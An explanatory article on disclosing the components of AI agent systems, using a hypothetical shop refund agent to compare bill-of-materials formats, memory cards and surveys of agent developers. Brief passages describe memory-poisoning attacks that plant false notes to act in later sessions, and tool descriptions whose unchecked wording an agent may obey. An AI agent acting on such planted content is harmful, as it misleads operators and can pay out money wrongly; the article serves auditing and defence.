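# Disclosing the Components of AI Agent Systems: Model, Tools, Memory and Retrieval

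## What an agent system is made of, and what it means to disclose it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses one action after another and carries them out through other software. It might search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay out money. The model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a given input. The system also includes standing instructions, ordinary program code, tools, stored notes and collections of documents, and these parts often come from different companies. Disclosing an agent's components means telling someone outside the team that runs it which parts it has, which versions they are, and what each contributed to a particular result.

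An agent system is a kind of compound AI system. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), the Berkeley AI research blog article that popularized the term, defines a compound AI system as one that handles AI tasks through several interacting components. These may be repeated calls to a model, retrievers (search components that fetch text) or external tools. An AI model alone, by contrast, is only a statistical model. The article also discusses whether ordinary code or a model should control the sequence of steps, the design choice that distinguishes agents from other compound systems. Google's AlphaCode 2 is a compound system with a fixed procedure, which generates up to a million candidate programs for a contest problem and then filters and scores them. ChatGPT Plus in early 2024 was an agent because the model itself determined when to call the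 web browser, the code interpreter or the image generator.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, search the shop's returns policy and pay refunds. An AI company supplies the model over the internet. A software vendor supplies the code around the model and the storage for the agent's notes, a payment company supplies the refund tool, and the shop's own staff write the instructions and the policy documents.

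### The parts

| Part | What it does | Usual supplier | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the text it receives into a reply or a request for a tool call | A model developer | With each new version |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's request | The operator, meaning the firm that runs the agent | Whenever someone edits it |
| Harness | Builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop | A software vendor or the model developer | With every release |
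| Tools | Let the agent look things up or act: order lookup, refund, email | The operator or outside firms | When the supplier alters the service or its description |
| Retrieval | Fetches passages or records from a collection and places them in the model's input | A vendor for the search software, the operator or third parties for the documents | With every edit to the documents or the search settings |
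| Memory | Keeps information from one session for later ones | A vendor for the store; the agent writes the contents | During use, possibly in every session |
| Permissions | Determine which tool calls run, which need approval and which fail | The operator, sometimes the user | When someone changes a setting |
| Trace | Records the inputs, model calls, retrievals, tool calls, approvals and results of one run | The harness writes it; the operator chooses what to keep | New for each run |

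*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, uses "harness" to mean everything except the model. It divides the harness into seven subsystems: the loop that alternates model calls with actions, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and the means of adding extensions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent uses the word the same way. As *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recounts, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. For disclosure, a narrower definition works better, with "harness" meaning only the ordinary code around the model, because tools, memory and permissions can each come from a different firm and change at different times.

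The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined has about a hundred lines of code, and the largest run to around a million. Harnesses also change often. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while two established developer tools, VSCode and GitHub CLI, averaged 0.6 to 0.8 over the same period. One of the harnesses updated itself automatically and displayed a notice afterwards. Users who see their agent get worse after such an update usually blame the model. Coding agents compete fiercely, and a customer-service product may well change more slowly, but its vendor is not obliged to tell the shop's customers about changes.

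The operator of an agent may have written only part of its system prompt. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) assembles the system prompt at the start of a run from six modules: the agent's identity, its stored memory, guidance on each tool, facts about the computer it runs on, behavioural rules, and "skills" for particular fields. With a harness like this, an operator that published its own instructions word for word would still leave the rest of the system prompt undisclosed.

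Tools also come with text. In the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools and data sources to agents, a tool definition contains a unique name, a description of what the tool does and a formal schema of the parameters it expects, plus an optional title and icons. The model uses the description to choose a tool, so if the payment company rewords it, the agent may behave differently even though the refund software has not changed. The specification recommends that servers that support change notices tell subscribed clients when the list of tools changes. But the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced for July 2026 also lets clients reuse a stored copy of the list for as long as the server permits. So at noon the shop's agent may be using a different description from the one on the payment company's server.

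Memory is the one component whose contents the developer does not supply. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists four kinds: the current conversation, stores that last for one session, long-term stores, and learned patterns of tool use. The first two are essentially the session's history and end with it. The long-term kinds matter most for disclosure, because what the agent wrote about a customer in March can affect what it does in June.

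Barbaste and colleagues found permissions ranging from a bare limit on cost and number of steps to a combination of policy rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and isolation by the operating system. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives the example of an agent that looks after electric vehicles. Some of its tools can only read data, some can only simulate, and those that act on a vehicle accept only reversible commands within fixed limits. A shop could similarly cap its agent's refunds at 100 euros unless an employee approves.

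How much a trace can record depends partly on where the other parts of the system keep their state. The July 2026 version of MCP removes the session that the protocol used to maintain between client and server. In a post on that version, Model Context Protocol (2026) advises servers that need to keep state between calls to issue an explicit identifier, which the model then passes back as an argument. An ordinary record of tool calls will include that identifier but could easily miss state held in the connection.

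### One step of a run

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it the full context every time. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' coding agents, this context consists of the system prompt and all earlier reasoning, tool calls and tool results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Anything that influences the agent at a given step does so through this function or its context.

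Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, writes one pass of the loop as a chain. The agent makes an observation and fetches relevant memory, draws a candidate action from the model given both, checks the candidate against rules, and executes what passes, which alters the environment and the memory. Xu's notation treats fetched material as memory. It helps to separate the documents that an agent searches from the notes that it writes, since different people control them, and then one step looks like this:

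```
aₜ  ~  M( · | p, hₜ, R(qₜ, Dₜ), mₜ )
mₜ₊₁ = U( mₜ, hₜ, aₜ, oₜ )
```

- aₜ is the action at step t, for instance a reply to the customer or a request to pay a refund. The sign "~" means "drawn from": the model gives each possible output a probability, so the same input can lead to different actions on different occasions.
- M is the model, in one exact version and with fixed settings for the random draw.
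- p is the prompt, here the system prompt together with the tool descriptions.
- hₜ is the history of the session up to this step: the customer's messages, the model's earlier outputs and the results of its tool calls.
- R(qₜ, Dₜ) stands for the passages that the search procedure R returns for the query qₜ from the collection Dₜ, as the collection stood at that moment.
- mₜ is the memory that the agent brings to the step. The rule U then updates it, using what the agent did and oₜ, the result that came back. At many steps U will leave the memory as it was.

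A company that names the exact version of the model its agent runs on has specified M but left p, h, R, q, D and m unspecified. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model pays a late refund in 90 out of 100 runs when the retrieved policy allows sixty days, and in 2 out of 100 when it allows thirty. Changing that one document produces the difference, even though the model, prompt, history and memory stay the same.

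The harness has no letter of its own because it is the arrangement of the other components. Its code computes queries, runs the search, applies the memory update and puts the pieces in order. It may also shorten them. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* checks whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold for compaction. If it has, the harness condenses the earlier material, and from then on hₜ is a condensed history rather than the full one. The permission check comes after the draw. The model's output is a proposal, and the shop loses money only if the check allows it.

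### Requested and automatic retrieval

A passage can reach the model's input by two routes. In requested retrieval, the model outputs a tool call such as "search the returns policy for late returns", and the harness runs the search and returns the result. In automatic retrieval, the harness searches without a tool call, typically using the customer's latest message as the query before the model has produced any output. In the formula, the query qₜ is one of the model's earlier outputs in requested retrieval and a product of the harness's code in automatic retrieval.

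Both routes are old and common. Zaharia and colleagues already distinguished systems that ask a model to write the search query from systems that search directly for the current context. The Model Context Protocol's documentation makes a similar distinction. It classes tools as "model-controlled" and resources, its name for data such as files, calendars and database records, as "application-driven", and it lists automatic inclusion in the model's context as one common way to use resources. Many coding agents automatically find and load text files with project notes. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the harness likewise copies the memory module's stored notes into the system prompt before the first model call.

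The record that operators are most likely to have is a log of the model's tool calls. MCP's documentation suggests activity logs that show all tool executions with their results. Requested retrieval appears in such a log as a call with a query and a result with passages, but automatic retrieval leaves no entry because it doesn't go through a tool call. An investigator who reads the log will see that the agent paid a refund without looking anything up, but not that the harness had added half a page of policy to the model's context.

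A complete record of the model's input would contain the missing passage, but not necessarily the query, the document's name and version, or the passages that the search ranked lower. The harness has to record those in a separate entry at the time of the search. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for recording what software does. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.40 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added a retrieval record separate from the record of a tool execution. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development" in April 2026, and a harness produces retrieval records only if its developers have programmed it to.

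### A wrong refund of 480 euros

The shop's agent refunds 480 euros for a coffee machine that the customer bought 45 days earlier, but the shop's current policy allows refunds only within 30 days. There are five possible explanations.

| Possible cause | What would have happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model update (M) | The AI company moved the shop to a new version, which treats the 30-day limit as a guideline | The exact model version in the record of the run; repeated runs of the same input on the old and the new version |
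| Prompt edit (p) | An employee shortened the instructions and deleted the sentence on late returns | Dated versions of the prompt, and the text that the model received that morning |
| Changed tool description (p) | The payment company removed the words "only for returns that staff have approved" | The tool list that the harness held at the time, next to the previous one |
| Outdated policy document (R, D) | The search returned last year's policy, which allowed sixty days | The query, the passages it returned and the versions of the documents they came from |
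| False memory note (m) | In an earlier session the agent noted that staff had granted this customer an extension | The note as the model read it, and the record of the session that wrote it |

All five produce the same line in the log of tool calls that change something (refund, order number, 480 euros), and the customer sees the same friendly message. The evidence that could tell the five explanations apart is scattered. The AI company knows when it switched versions, the shop has the history of its prompt if somebody kept one, the payment company has the old tool description, and the vendor has the memory notes on its servers. Each company can check its own part and truthfully report that it works as intended.

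The memory note is the hardest part to trace to its origin. Chu describes attacks in which someone plants a false entry in one session and it takes effect in another, perhaps weeks later. The write and the later read both look normal, and no single session contains evidence of both. The same gap exists when the agent records a false note by mistake. The trace of the refund would show a note about an extension, but only the trace of the earlier conversation could show that no employee had granted one.

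Finding a suspicious item in the input, such as the outdated policy, does not prove that it caused the payment either. The model might have paid anyway, so an investigator would want to swap in the current policy, hold everything else fixed and run the step many times. If the agent pays in only one run out of twenty, ten repeats will produce no payments about 60 percent of the time by chance (0.95 to the power of 10), so ten runs without a payment prove very little. The payment may also have required two changes together, such as the deleted sentence and the old document. In that case, there is no single answer to which component failed, although there is still an answer to who should fix what.

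### Design, configuration and run

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that people often conflate transparency, auditability and accountability. Transparency means that people outside the system's developers and operators can get information about how it works. Auditability means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. Accountability means that somebody can use that evidence to judge compliance, and that the responsible party has to answer for a breach. The last two definitions follow *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that accountability requires auditability and sets out formal conditions for auditability. Usage varies, though. The ethicist Virginia Dignum, quoted in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), describes accountability as a need to explain and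 justify one's decisions to those one deals with, which emphasizes giving reasons more than assigning blame.

"Disclosing the agent" can mean disclosing its design, its current configuration or a single run. The design is what kinds of parts the system has and how they connect. The shop's vendor could state that the agent searches policy documents, keeps notes on customers and pays refunds through an outside service. That statement might stay true for a year, but it rules out none of the five causes. The current configuration covers the exact model version, the text of the prompt, the tool definitions, the permission settings and the state of the document collection on a given date. One format for it is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components with their versions and origins. Configuration records can expose the prompt edit and the new tool description, as long as somebody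 preserved the configuration from that morning. They can't show which passage the search returned or which note the harness loaded for this customer. Finding that out requires the trace of the run itself.

The three objects also become available at different times. Nian and colleagues observe that before deployment one can inspect code and configuration but not what the system does, and that afterwards nobody can recreate evidence that was never captured. A developer can write up a design years later, but can disclose a run only if someone arranged beforehand to record it.

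Disclosure can be made to the public, to customers or to auditors. The public includes researchers, journalists and prospective buyers, who mostly want to know what sort of system this is. Customers want to know what they depend on, and a system with parts from several firms has a chain of them: the vendor is a customer of the AI company, the shop is a customer of the vendor, and the owner of the coffee machine is a customer of the shop. Auditors, who may be a regulator's staff or a firm hired by the shop, need evidence on particular runs and can agree to keep it confidential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work along similar lines. It asks developers to build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and the influence of retrieved information on decisions, and to give end users a view of what the agent did on their behalf. It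 asks deployers to configure the logs and protect them against tampering.

A vendor can choose separately who sees each object. It might publish its design, give the configuration to paying customers under contract, and let only auditors see individual runs. Publishing the trace of the refund would be a bad idea because it contains the customer's name, purchases and stored notes, but if the shop's auditor couldn't see it, the shop would have to guess which of five causes was responsible.

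## Proposed formats for listing an agent's components

Most proposals for disclosing an agent's configuration adapt the software bill of materials (SBOM), a document that software companies already exchange. An SBOM lists the components in a piece of software and the dependencies between them. Most programs contain a lot of code that other people wrote. When somebody discovers a security flaw in a widely used library, a company can search its SBOMs for the products that use that library instead of having to ask its developers.

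### Software bills of materials and their AI extensions

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) on 29 July 2026, replacing a list from 2021. The number of minimum data fields rose from seven to 17, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, but the document creates no new legal duty. One of the new fields is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone, so a company can identify a component exactly without publishing it.

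ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* describes two further changes that matter for agents. The old list required only top-level components, while the new one also requires the components of those components, at any depth. An SBOM's author must now also distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding. An agent's vendor may well have gaps of both kinds, since it might not know how the AI company filters the model's inputs and might not want to publish its own prompt.

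CISA's guidance accepts two formats, SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) and CycloneDX. SPDX added support for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. The latest ratified version of CycloneDX, 1.7, came out in October 2025 and became a formal standard that December as Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). CycloneDX 2.0 is due in autumn 2026. Older versions of both formats remain in use. For example, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) uses SPDX 2.3 and CycloneDX 1.5.

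A list with such AI extensions is usually called an AI-BOM or ML-BOM. CycloneDX has had these extensions since version 1.5, released in June 2023. According to FOSSA, which sells SBOM management software, that version can record a model's intended use, the parent models it derives from, its limitations, ethical considerations, and the hardware and software it needs to run. Version 1.6 added energy consumption and carbon emissions. CISA's new minimum elements contain no AI fields, so CISA refers readers to separate guidance that it issued with a G7 working group in May 2026.

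All of this describes the model as a product. An AI-BOM describes M in the formula for one step of a run more fully, including where the model came from and what data went into it, but does not cover the retrieved passages, the memory or what the agent may do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of a dependency list that includes a browser library but does not show whether the agent can send an email without approval.

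### Lists for agents

Three proposals from 2026 address this gap. The shortest, the Agent Bill of Materials in Chu's survey of agent security, identifies an agent's tool servers and includes hashes of its system prompt, tools and initial memory. Chu supplies a formal schema and a validator, which can check an entry's form but not whether its contents are true.

The hash of the initial memory only helps establish what the memory contained at delivery. If the shop's vendor delivers the agent with an empty memory or a few prepared notes, an auditor who later obtains that initial memory can confirm that it matches the hash and look for the note about the customer's extension. If the note isn't there, it must have been added in a later session. The hash can't identify which session, and it no longer matches the memory in use once the agent adds a note.

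Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, start from the tools. Their Semantic MCP-BOM is a list for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Since the model reads each tool's description, a reviewer needs to see what that description tells the model it may do. For each tool, the list records:

- the name, the description and the schema of its parameters,
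- which parameters are high-risk, such as a recipient, a web address or a payment destination,
- whether the tool is a "source" of protected data, a "sink" through which data or money can leave, or both,
- where the boundary between trusted and untrusted content runs,
- which checks the server itself performs, and whether it keeps a log that includes the arguments of each call.

Hao and Tan treat a rule that exists only in a tool's description as a developer's mistake. In the coffee machine case, the refund tool's description used to include the words "only for returns that staff have approved". If the payment company's server never checked for an approval, the tool had this flaw, because the rule depended entirely on how the model read those words. A Semantic MCP-BOM would have exposed the weakness before anyone changed the wording.

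Memory fits less well into a list of tool servers. *memorywire* (2026) points out that MCP has no category for memory, so a developer who connects a memory store through it typically exposes three ordinary tools, "remember", "recall" and "forget". A reviewer would then find the store among the tools, with no standard field for what kinds of memory it holds or who governs them. The paper promotes its own protocol, which its developers intend to propose as an extension of MCP.

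AgentRiskBOM, the most extensive of the three lists, focuses on the agent's authority (what it can access, remember, change and delegate) and on what its operator could prove afterwards. Dutta and Moharir designed it as an additional layer that links to an existing SBOM and AI-BOM for software and model details. Its ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity, model, prompts, tools, memory and data, orchestration, autonomy, dealings with other agents, logging, and the origin of the entry itself. It stores hashes of prompts rather than their text because Dutta and Moharir believe a format that required full disclosure of proprietary prompts would fail in practice.

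### An entry for the refund agent

This is how the shop might fill in the main fields of the three formats. The details are invented.

| Field | Format | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | AgentRiskBOM | Customer service; answers questions and pays refunds |
| Model | AgentRiskBOM | The AI company's model, version of 14 August, running on the AI company's servers |
| System prompt | AgentRiskBOM, Agent Bill of Materials | Hash 3f9a…; staff can edit it without review |
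| Initial memory | Agent Bill of Materials | Hash of an empty store |
| Memory retention | AgentRiskBOM | Notes on customers, kept for 24 months |
| Document sources | AgentRiskBOM | Returns policy; trusted; only staff can edit it |
| Refund tool, description | Semantic MCP-BOM | "Pays a refund. Only for returns that staff have approved." |
| Refund tool, role and risky parameters | Semantic MCP-BOM | Sink; amount and receiving account |
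| Refund tool, checks on the server | Semantic MCP-BOM | Order number must exist; no check for staff approval |
| Credentials | AgentRiskBOM | Can read all orders and pay from the shop's main account |
| Autonomy and approval gates | AgentRiskBOM | Pays up to 500 euros alone; an employee approves larger amounts |
| Logging | AgentRiskBOM | Tool calls for 90 days; no retrieved passages; memory writes unknown |

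Someone who had to fill in this table before launch would probably have noticed that nothing enforces staff approval for a refund of 480 euros, and that the shop keeps no record of automatic retrieval. I think such lists are most useful for catching gaps like these, because the person filling one in has to find out the answers.

To investigate the refund, the shop would want to compare two accurate entries, one from the week before and one from the morning of the refund. Like any configuration record, these entries could show a change to the model version, prompt or tool description, but not the outdated policy or the false memory note.

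The "unknown" in the last row is ambiguous. AgentRiskBOM allows the values "unknown", "not applicable" and "inherited from another document". If the vendor knows how it logs memory writes but chooses not to say, the shop's entry looks the same as if nobody had checked. The distinction that CISA now requires for SBOMs would help.

### The evaluation of AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir tested their format on 13 documented open-source agents, including the coding tools Aider and OpenHands, the document assistant PrivateGPT and the multi-agent framework AutoGen. All 13 entries passed an automatic check of their structure. The average completeness of the field groups exceeded 75 percent for coding agents, document-retrieval agents and multi-agent systems alike, so people can fill in the format for quite different designs.

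They then compared AgentRiskBOM with older formats on 16 "capability dimensions", giving one point for a proper field and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1 for an SBOM, 1.5 for an AI-BOM and 2 for an ML-BOM. It got full points on 13 dimensions, and the older formats scored zero on all of them. On the other three, which are software dependencies, model metadata and the origin of datasets, AgentRiskBOM got two half points, for the same total as the SBOM and less than the other two formats.

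Dutta and Moharir chose the 13 dimensions themselves, and someone interested mainly in licences and training data could have produced the opposite ranking. Two of the dimensions, the comparison of versions by risk and the "forensic readiness score", are functions of their software more than fields in a list. Some of the zeros are also debatable. For example, AI-BOMs get a zero for prompts, but Hao and Tan describe existing AI extensions as covering prompts and the settings a model runs with. The narrower claim that the older formats have no standard place for approval gates or autonomy levels seems right regardless of the scores.

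The 52 risk scenarios fall into 14 categories and did not involve any attacks. For each category, Dutta and Moharir defined the fields a reviewer would need to notice that the risk applies to an agent, then checked whether each format had them. AgentRiskBOM made 100 percent of the applicable categories visible, compared with 20.9 percent for an AI-BOM-like view and 10.5 percent for an SBOM-like view. This test is close to circular. For instance, the category "missing approval" requires fields for approval rules, the risk level of tools, the autonomy level and approval logs, all of which come from AgentRiskBOM itself.

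To test whether the format could reveal changes, Dutta and Moharir made up to three random edits to each of the 13 entries. They added tools, raised autonomy levels, removed approval gates, switched off logging or changed the model provider. Their program found all 33 edits and classified each correctly. But any program that compares two structured files will find changed values, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. Dutta and Moharir limit their claim to changes that the format represents. The shop's problem would arise before any comparison, because the payment company reworded its tool description and nobody at the shop knew that the entry needed an update.

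Seven of the 13 agents fell into the paper's high-risk quadrant, meaning they combine a high autonomy level with access to high-risk tools. Dutta and Moharir present this as a guide to where to look first, not as a judgment of safety. Their overall risk score also accounts for data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance, and it placed only AutoGPT, with 71 out of 100, in the "High" band. A second scoring formula with different weights ranked the agents in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order) but gave them the same label only 46 percent of the time. A buyer could use the ranking to decide which agent to examine first, but I wouldn't rely on the label.

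Auditability scores were low everywhere. They combine fields such as logging, log retention, tamper protection and control over prompt changes. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents built around document retrieval, for which a record of what they fetched matters most, averaged 21.0. These figures describe the entries for open-source projects, and a company that deploys one can add its own logging.

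None of these tests checked a company's declarations against its running system or counted incidents before and after anyone adopted the format. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that AgentRiskBOM depends on accurate declarations about tools, credentials, memory, approval and logging. A digital signature doesn't ensure that those declarations are accurate. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) explains that the new signature field helps a recipient confirm that an SBOM is genuine and unaltered, but fully verifying its accuracy goes beyond the minimum elements.

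### A test with planted mistakes

The evaluation of the Semantic MCP-BOM comes a little closer to real software. Hao and Tan built three tool servers, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, each in one version with typical mistakes and another with fixes. They then checked which fields a list needs for an automatic rule to find four kinds of mistake: policy hidden in a description, unrestricted high-risk parameters, missing logs and missing checks on the server.

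The rules found nothing when given only component names. Adding the parameter schemas didn't help, because a schema can show that a field accepts any text but not that the text is a payment destination. With the full set of fields, the rules found all 12 mistakes but also raised nine false alarms in the 12 cases without a mistake. Hao and Tan report an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.727. A rule that raised an alarm in all 24 cases would have scored 0.667. The fields contain the information a reviewer needs, but the automatic checks that use them are still crude.

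A lower risk score also didn't guarantee a safer agent. For the document server, the "residual risk" that Hao and Tan calculate from the list fell from 15.75 to 5.40 after hardening, but the attack success rate rose from 8.3 to 25 percent. They report only 36 runs for this comparison, so the increase may be chance.

Two further kinds of mistake can't be found from the list. In the email workflow, the list shows that one tool reads protected messages and another sends messages out, so a leak is possible, but only a trace can show that the text of a protected message ended up in an outgoing one. Hao and Tan therefore let a list entry link to evidence from particular runs.

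CycloneDX 2.0 would bring some of these ideas into a mainstream standard. According to CycloneDX's announcement, the new version will have fields for an agent's declared behaviour (what it may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval) and separate fields for its observed behaviour. Each claim will include who made it, the method, the evidence and a level of confidence, and a supplier's claim can be listed alongside an independent auditor's contradictory one. That would be an improvement on a bare "yes" in a field for approval gates. The announcement also mentions that an agent could produce the record of its observed behaviour itself, in which case someone else should check the record.

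### Rebuilding a system from its list

A complete list should let someone else rebuild the system and get the same result. Radanliev and colleagues measured this for conventional data analyses in R and Python, such as anonymizing records and fitting a regression, rather than for AI agents. Their "agentic AI bill of materials" is called agentic because three rule-based modules compile it. The first profiles the software environment before a run, the second tracks which libraries the program loads while running, and the third assesses whether known security flaws are exploitable in that environment. (The first module is called MCP, for Model-Container Profiler, and is unrelated to the Model Context Protocol.)

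The main measure is a "reproducibility score", the percentage of output files, environment details and judgements about security flaws that match when somebody reruns the analysis. The new method scored 98.6 percent. Three existing tools served as baselines. ReproZip, which packages an experiment for replay, scored 87.4 percent; SciUnit, which validates individual units of scientific work, scored 73.2 percent; and ProvStore, which stores descriptions of where data came from, scored 61.8 percent. None of the three is meant to judge security flaws, so the combined score penalizes them for lacking that function. Radanliev and colleagues recognize this and also report each part of the score separately.

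| Method | Identical output files | Equivalent results | Matching environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI bill of materials | 96.4% | 98.6% | 100% |
| ReproZip | 72.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| SciUnit | 68.5% | 91.2% | 71.4% |
| ProvStore | 22.6% | 57.8% | 18.3% |

The "equivalent" measure allows tiny numerical differences. On that measure, the advantage over SciUnit is about seven points, and ReproZip is within about five points of a perfect match on the environment.

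I would not expect figures like these for the refund agent. A regression rerun with the same data and software gives practically the same numbers, but a language model's output involves a random draw, and the shop can't reinstall a model that runs on the AI company's servers. The shop could still use one technique from Radanliev and colleagues, who compute a single hash over the component list, the script, the settings and the output. The hash ties a result to the exact list that was in force when the program produced it. A similar link would at least let the shop tell which version of its entry applied to the refund.

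### A card for memory systems

Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, and the AI research institute Mila have drafted a different sort of document for an agent's memory. Their Agent Memory System Card is a long questionnaire that the provider of a memory system would answer in prose. Mozilla's *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* gives six topics for the overview at the top:

- Performance: what evidence is there that the memory improves results for its intended use?
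- Contextual integrity: what evidence is there that information stays away from users, applications and workspaces without authorization?
- Editability: how can users inspect, correct and permanently delete memories?
- Memory preference: how can users control what the system remembers?
- Portability: how can users take their memories to another system?
- Data governance: what control do users or administrators have over where the memories are physically stored?

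A component list would record that the refund agent has a memory store, that the store keeps notes for 24 months and perhaps that it logs each write. It would not cover how the coffee machine's owner could find out that the agent holds a note about her, or get the note corrected. The card also requires evidence where a list requires only a declaration. A vendor can easily answer "yes" under access control, but one that has to describe how it tested for leaks between customers may discover that it never tested for them.

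The card has no overall rating and no score for the trade-off between privacy and performance. Mozilla leaves that judgement to the reader, which seems sensible because a hospital and a research assistant need different things from a memory. But prose answers are harder to compare automatically than fields, and a provider can answer vaguely. So far Mozilla has a draft template with a fictional example, and has invited comments on both. It also offers a separate open-source benchmark that providers can use to produce evidence for their answers.

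The card describes the memory system as a product, so one card could serve every shop that buys it. It would not include the note about the extension. The proposed Auditability Card, by contrast, covers the evidence a system keeps of its runs.

### Contents that change and services that others run

Any list describes a system at one moment. This works fairly well for ordinary software, because a program stays the same until someone installs an update. But the shop's agent may write notes after every conversation. If it has 300 conversations a day, an accurate hash of its memory could need 300 updates a day, and the shop would have to keep every version to know what the memory contained at any given time, which would turn the list into a trace. The same problem applies to the policy documents, to a lesser degree, and to the tool descriptions that the harness fetches from outside servers.

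CISA and its co-authors face a milder form of this problem with cloud software. According to Help Net Security, they are concerned that cloud services change constantly, that responsibility is split between the company that builds a service and the one that runs it, and that a new SBOM for every change could create too much paperwork for both. They suggest automated snapshots and leave open whether to add fields for cloud services later. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian cyber security agency that co-authored the guidance, likewise says that AI systems and cloud services may require additional elements.

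Snapshots help with parts that the shop can see, but not when an outside company changes a service and keeps its name. A hash requires a file, and the shop has no file for the model or for the payment company's software. It can hash the tool description it received, but the payment company could rewrite the tool's code without changing that description, which may not have been accurate in the first place. Version numbers have the same weakness. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* recommends raising a list's version number by one whenever somebody modifies the list, but the shop won't know to modify its list if it doesn't know that a service has changed.

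One partial remedy is to describe the service separately from the model it claims to provide. *AGENT-O* (2026), a formal vocabulary for reporting on health-care agents, has separate entries for a versioned model specification and for the running deployment of that model. An auditor can then ask who vouches that the deployment matches the specification, though for a hosted model only the AI company can do so.

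The shop's contracts could require suppliers to give notice of changes. The shop could also send the agent the same fifty test requests every morning, in a copy of the system that can't pay out money, and compare the results with the previous day's. The tests would probably catch a new model version that treats the 30-day limit as a guideline, if they include late returns and are repeated enough to allow for random variation. The shop still wouldn't know which supplier had changed something, and the tests would miss a change that affects only customers with a particular note in the agent's memory.

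## Surveys of what agent developers publish

The formats for listing an agent's components are mostly proposals, so anyone who wants to know what developers disclose today has to read product pages, help articles, system cards and terms of service. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, describing the products as of 31 December 2025. They relied on public information and developers' replies to a draft, and ran no experiments on the agents.

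### How the index chose and coded its entries

The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant agents, which produced 95 candidates. They compared the list with other databases and consulted two experts on Chinese products. An agent then had to meet three sets of criteria:

- Agency (all required): it works with little oversight, pursues a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, can change things outside the conversation, and copes with loosely specified tasks.
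- Impact (one is enough): it attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, its developer is worth at least a billion dollars, or its developer belongs to certain groups of leading AI companies.
- Practicality (all required): the public can get it, it works without programming, and it can do general-purpose tasks.

Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 are enterprise products, mostly platforms on which companies build agents for their own work.

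The shop's refund agent would not qualify, because it only does customer service, but the platform its vendor built it on might. For platforms, Staufer and colleagues described the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. The shop could learn from such an entry what the platform allows, but not which tools, limits or logs its own vendor chose.

Seven authors did the coding. Each coded the same fields for all 30 agents to keep the standard consistent, and at least one colleague reviewed every entry. Reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries. That rate is low, but people checking an existing answer probably disagree with it less often than people coding from scratch. The team also had GPT-5.2 look for errors in the entries using web search, and checked its suggestions by hand.

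The coding uses "none found" when there is no public information and "none" when absence is confirmed. In December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and gave it four weeks to correct them. Twenty-three percent of the companies replied in some form, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so most entries have not been confirmed by anyone with inside knowledge.

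### Results by component

| Component | What the index reports for the 30 agents | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Most rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini; 9 let the customer choose between providers | Which version handled a given request |
| System prompt | No field | Everything about it |
| Harness | 7 open source, 23 fully closed | Which release was running, and with what settings |
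| Tools | 20 support MCP | Which tools an operator connected, and their descriptions |
| Retrieval | No field of its own; data sources come under "observation space" | What the agent searched, and how |
| Memory | A field for each agent, but no total in the paper | Discussed below |
| Permissions | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent; 9 document isolation from the rest of the computer | The limits in a particular deployment |
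| Trace | 10 show detailed traces, 6 only summarized reasoning | Whether the trace includes automatic retrieval |

The index has no separate fields for the system prompt or retrieval, which limits the survey. Two of the five possible causes of the wrong refund, the shortened instructions and the outdated policy document, fall in those components.

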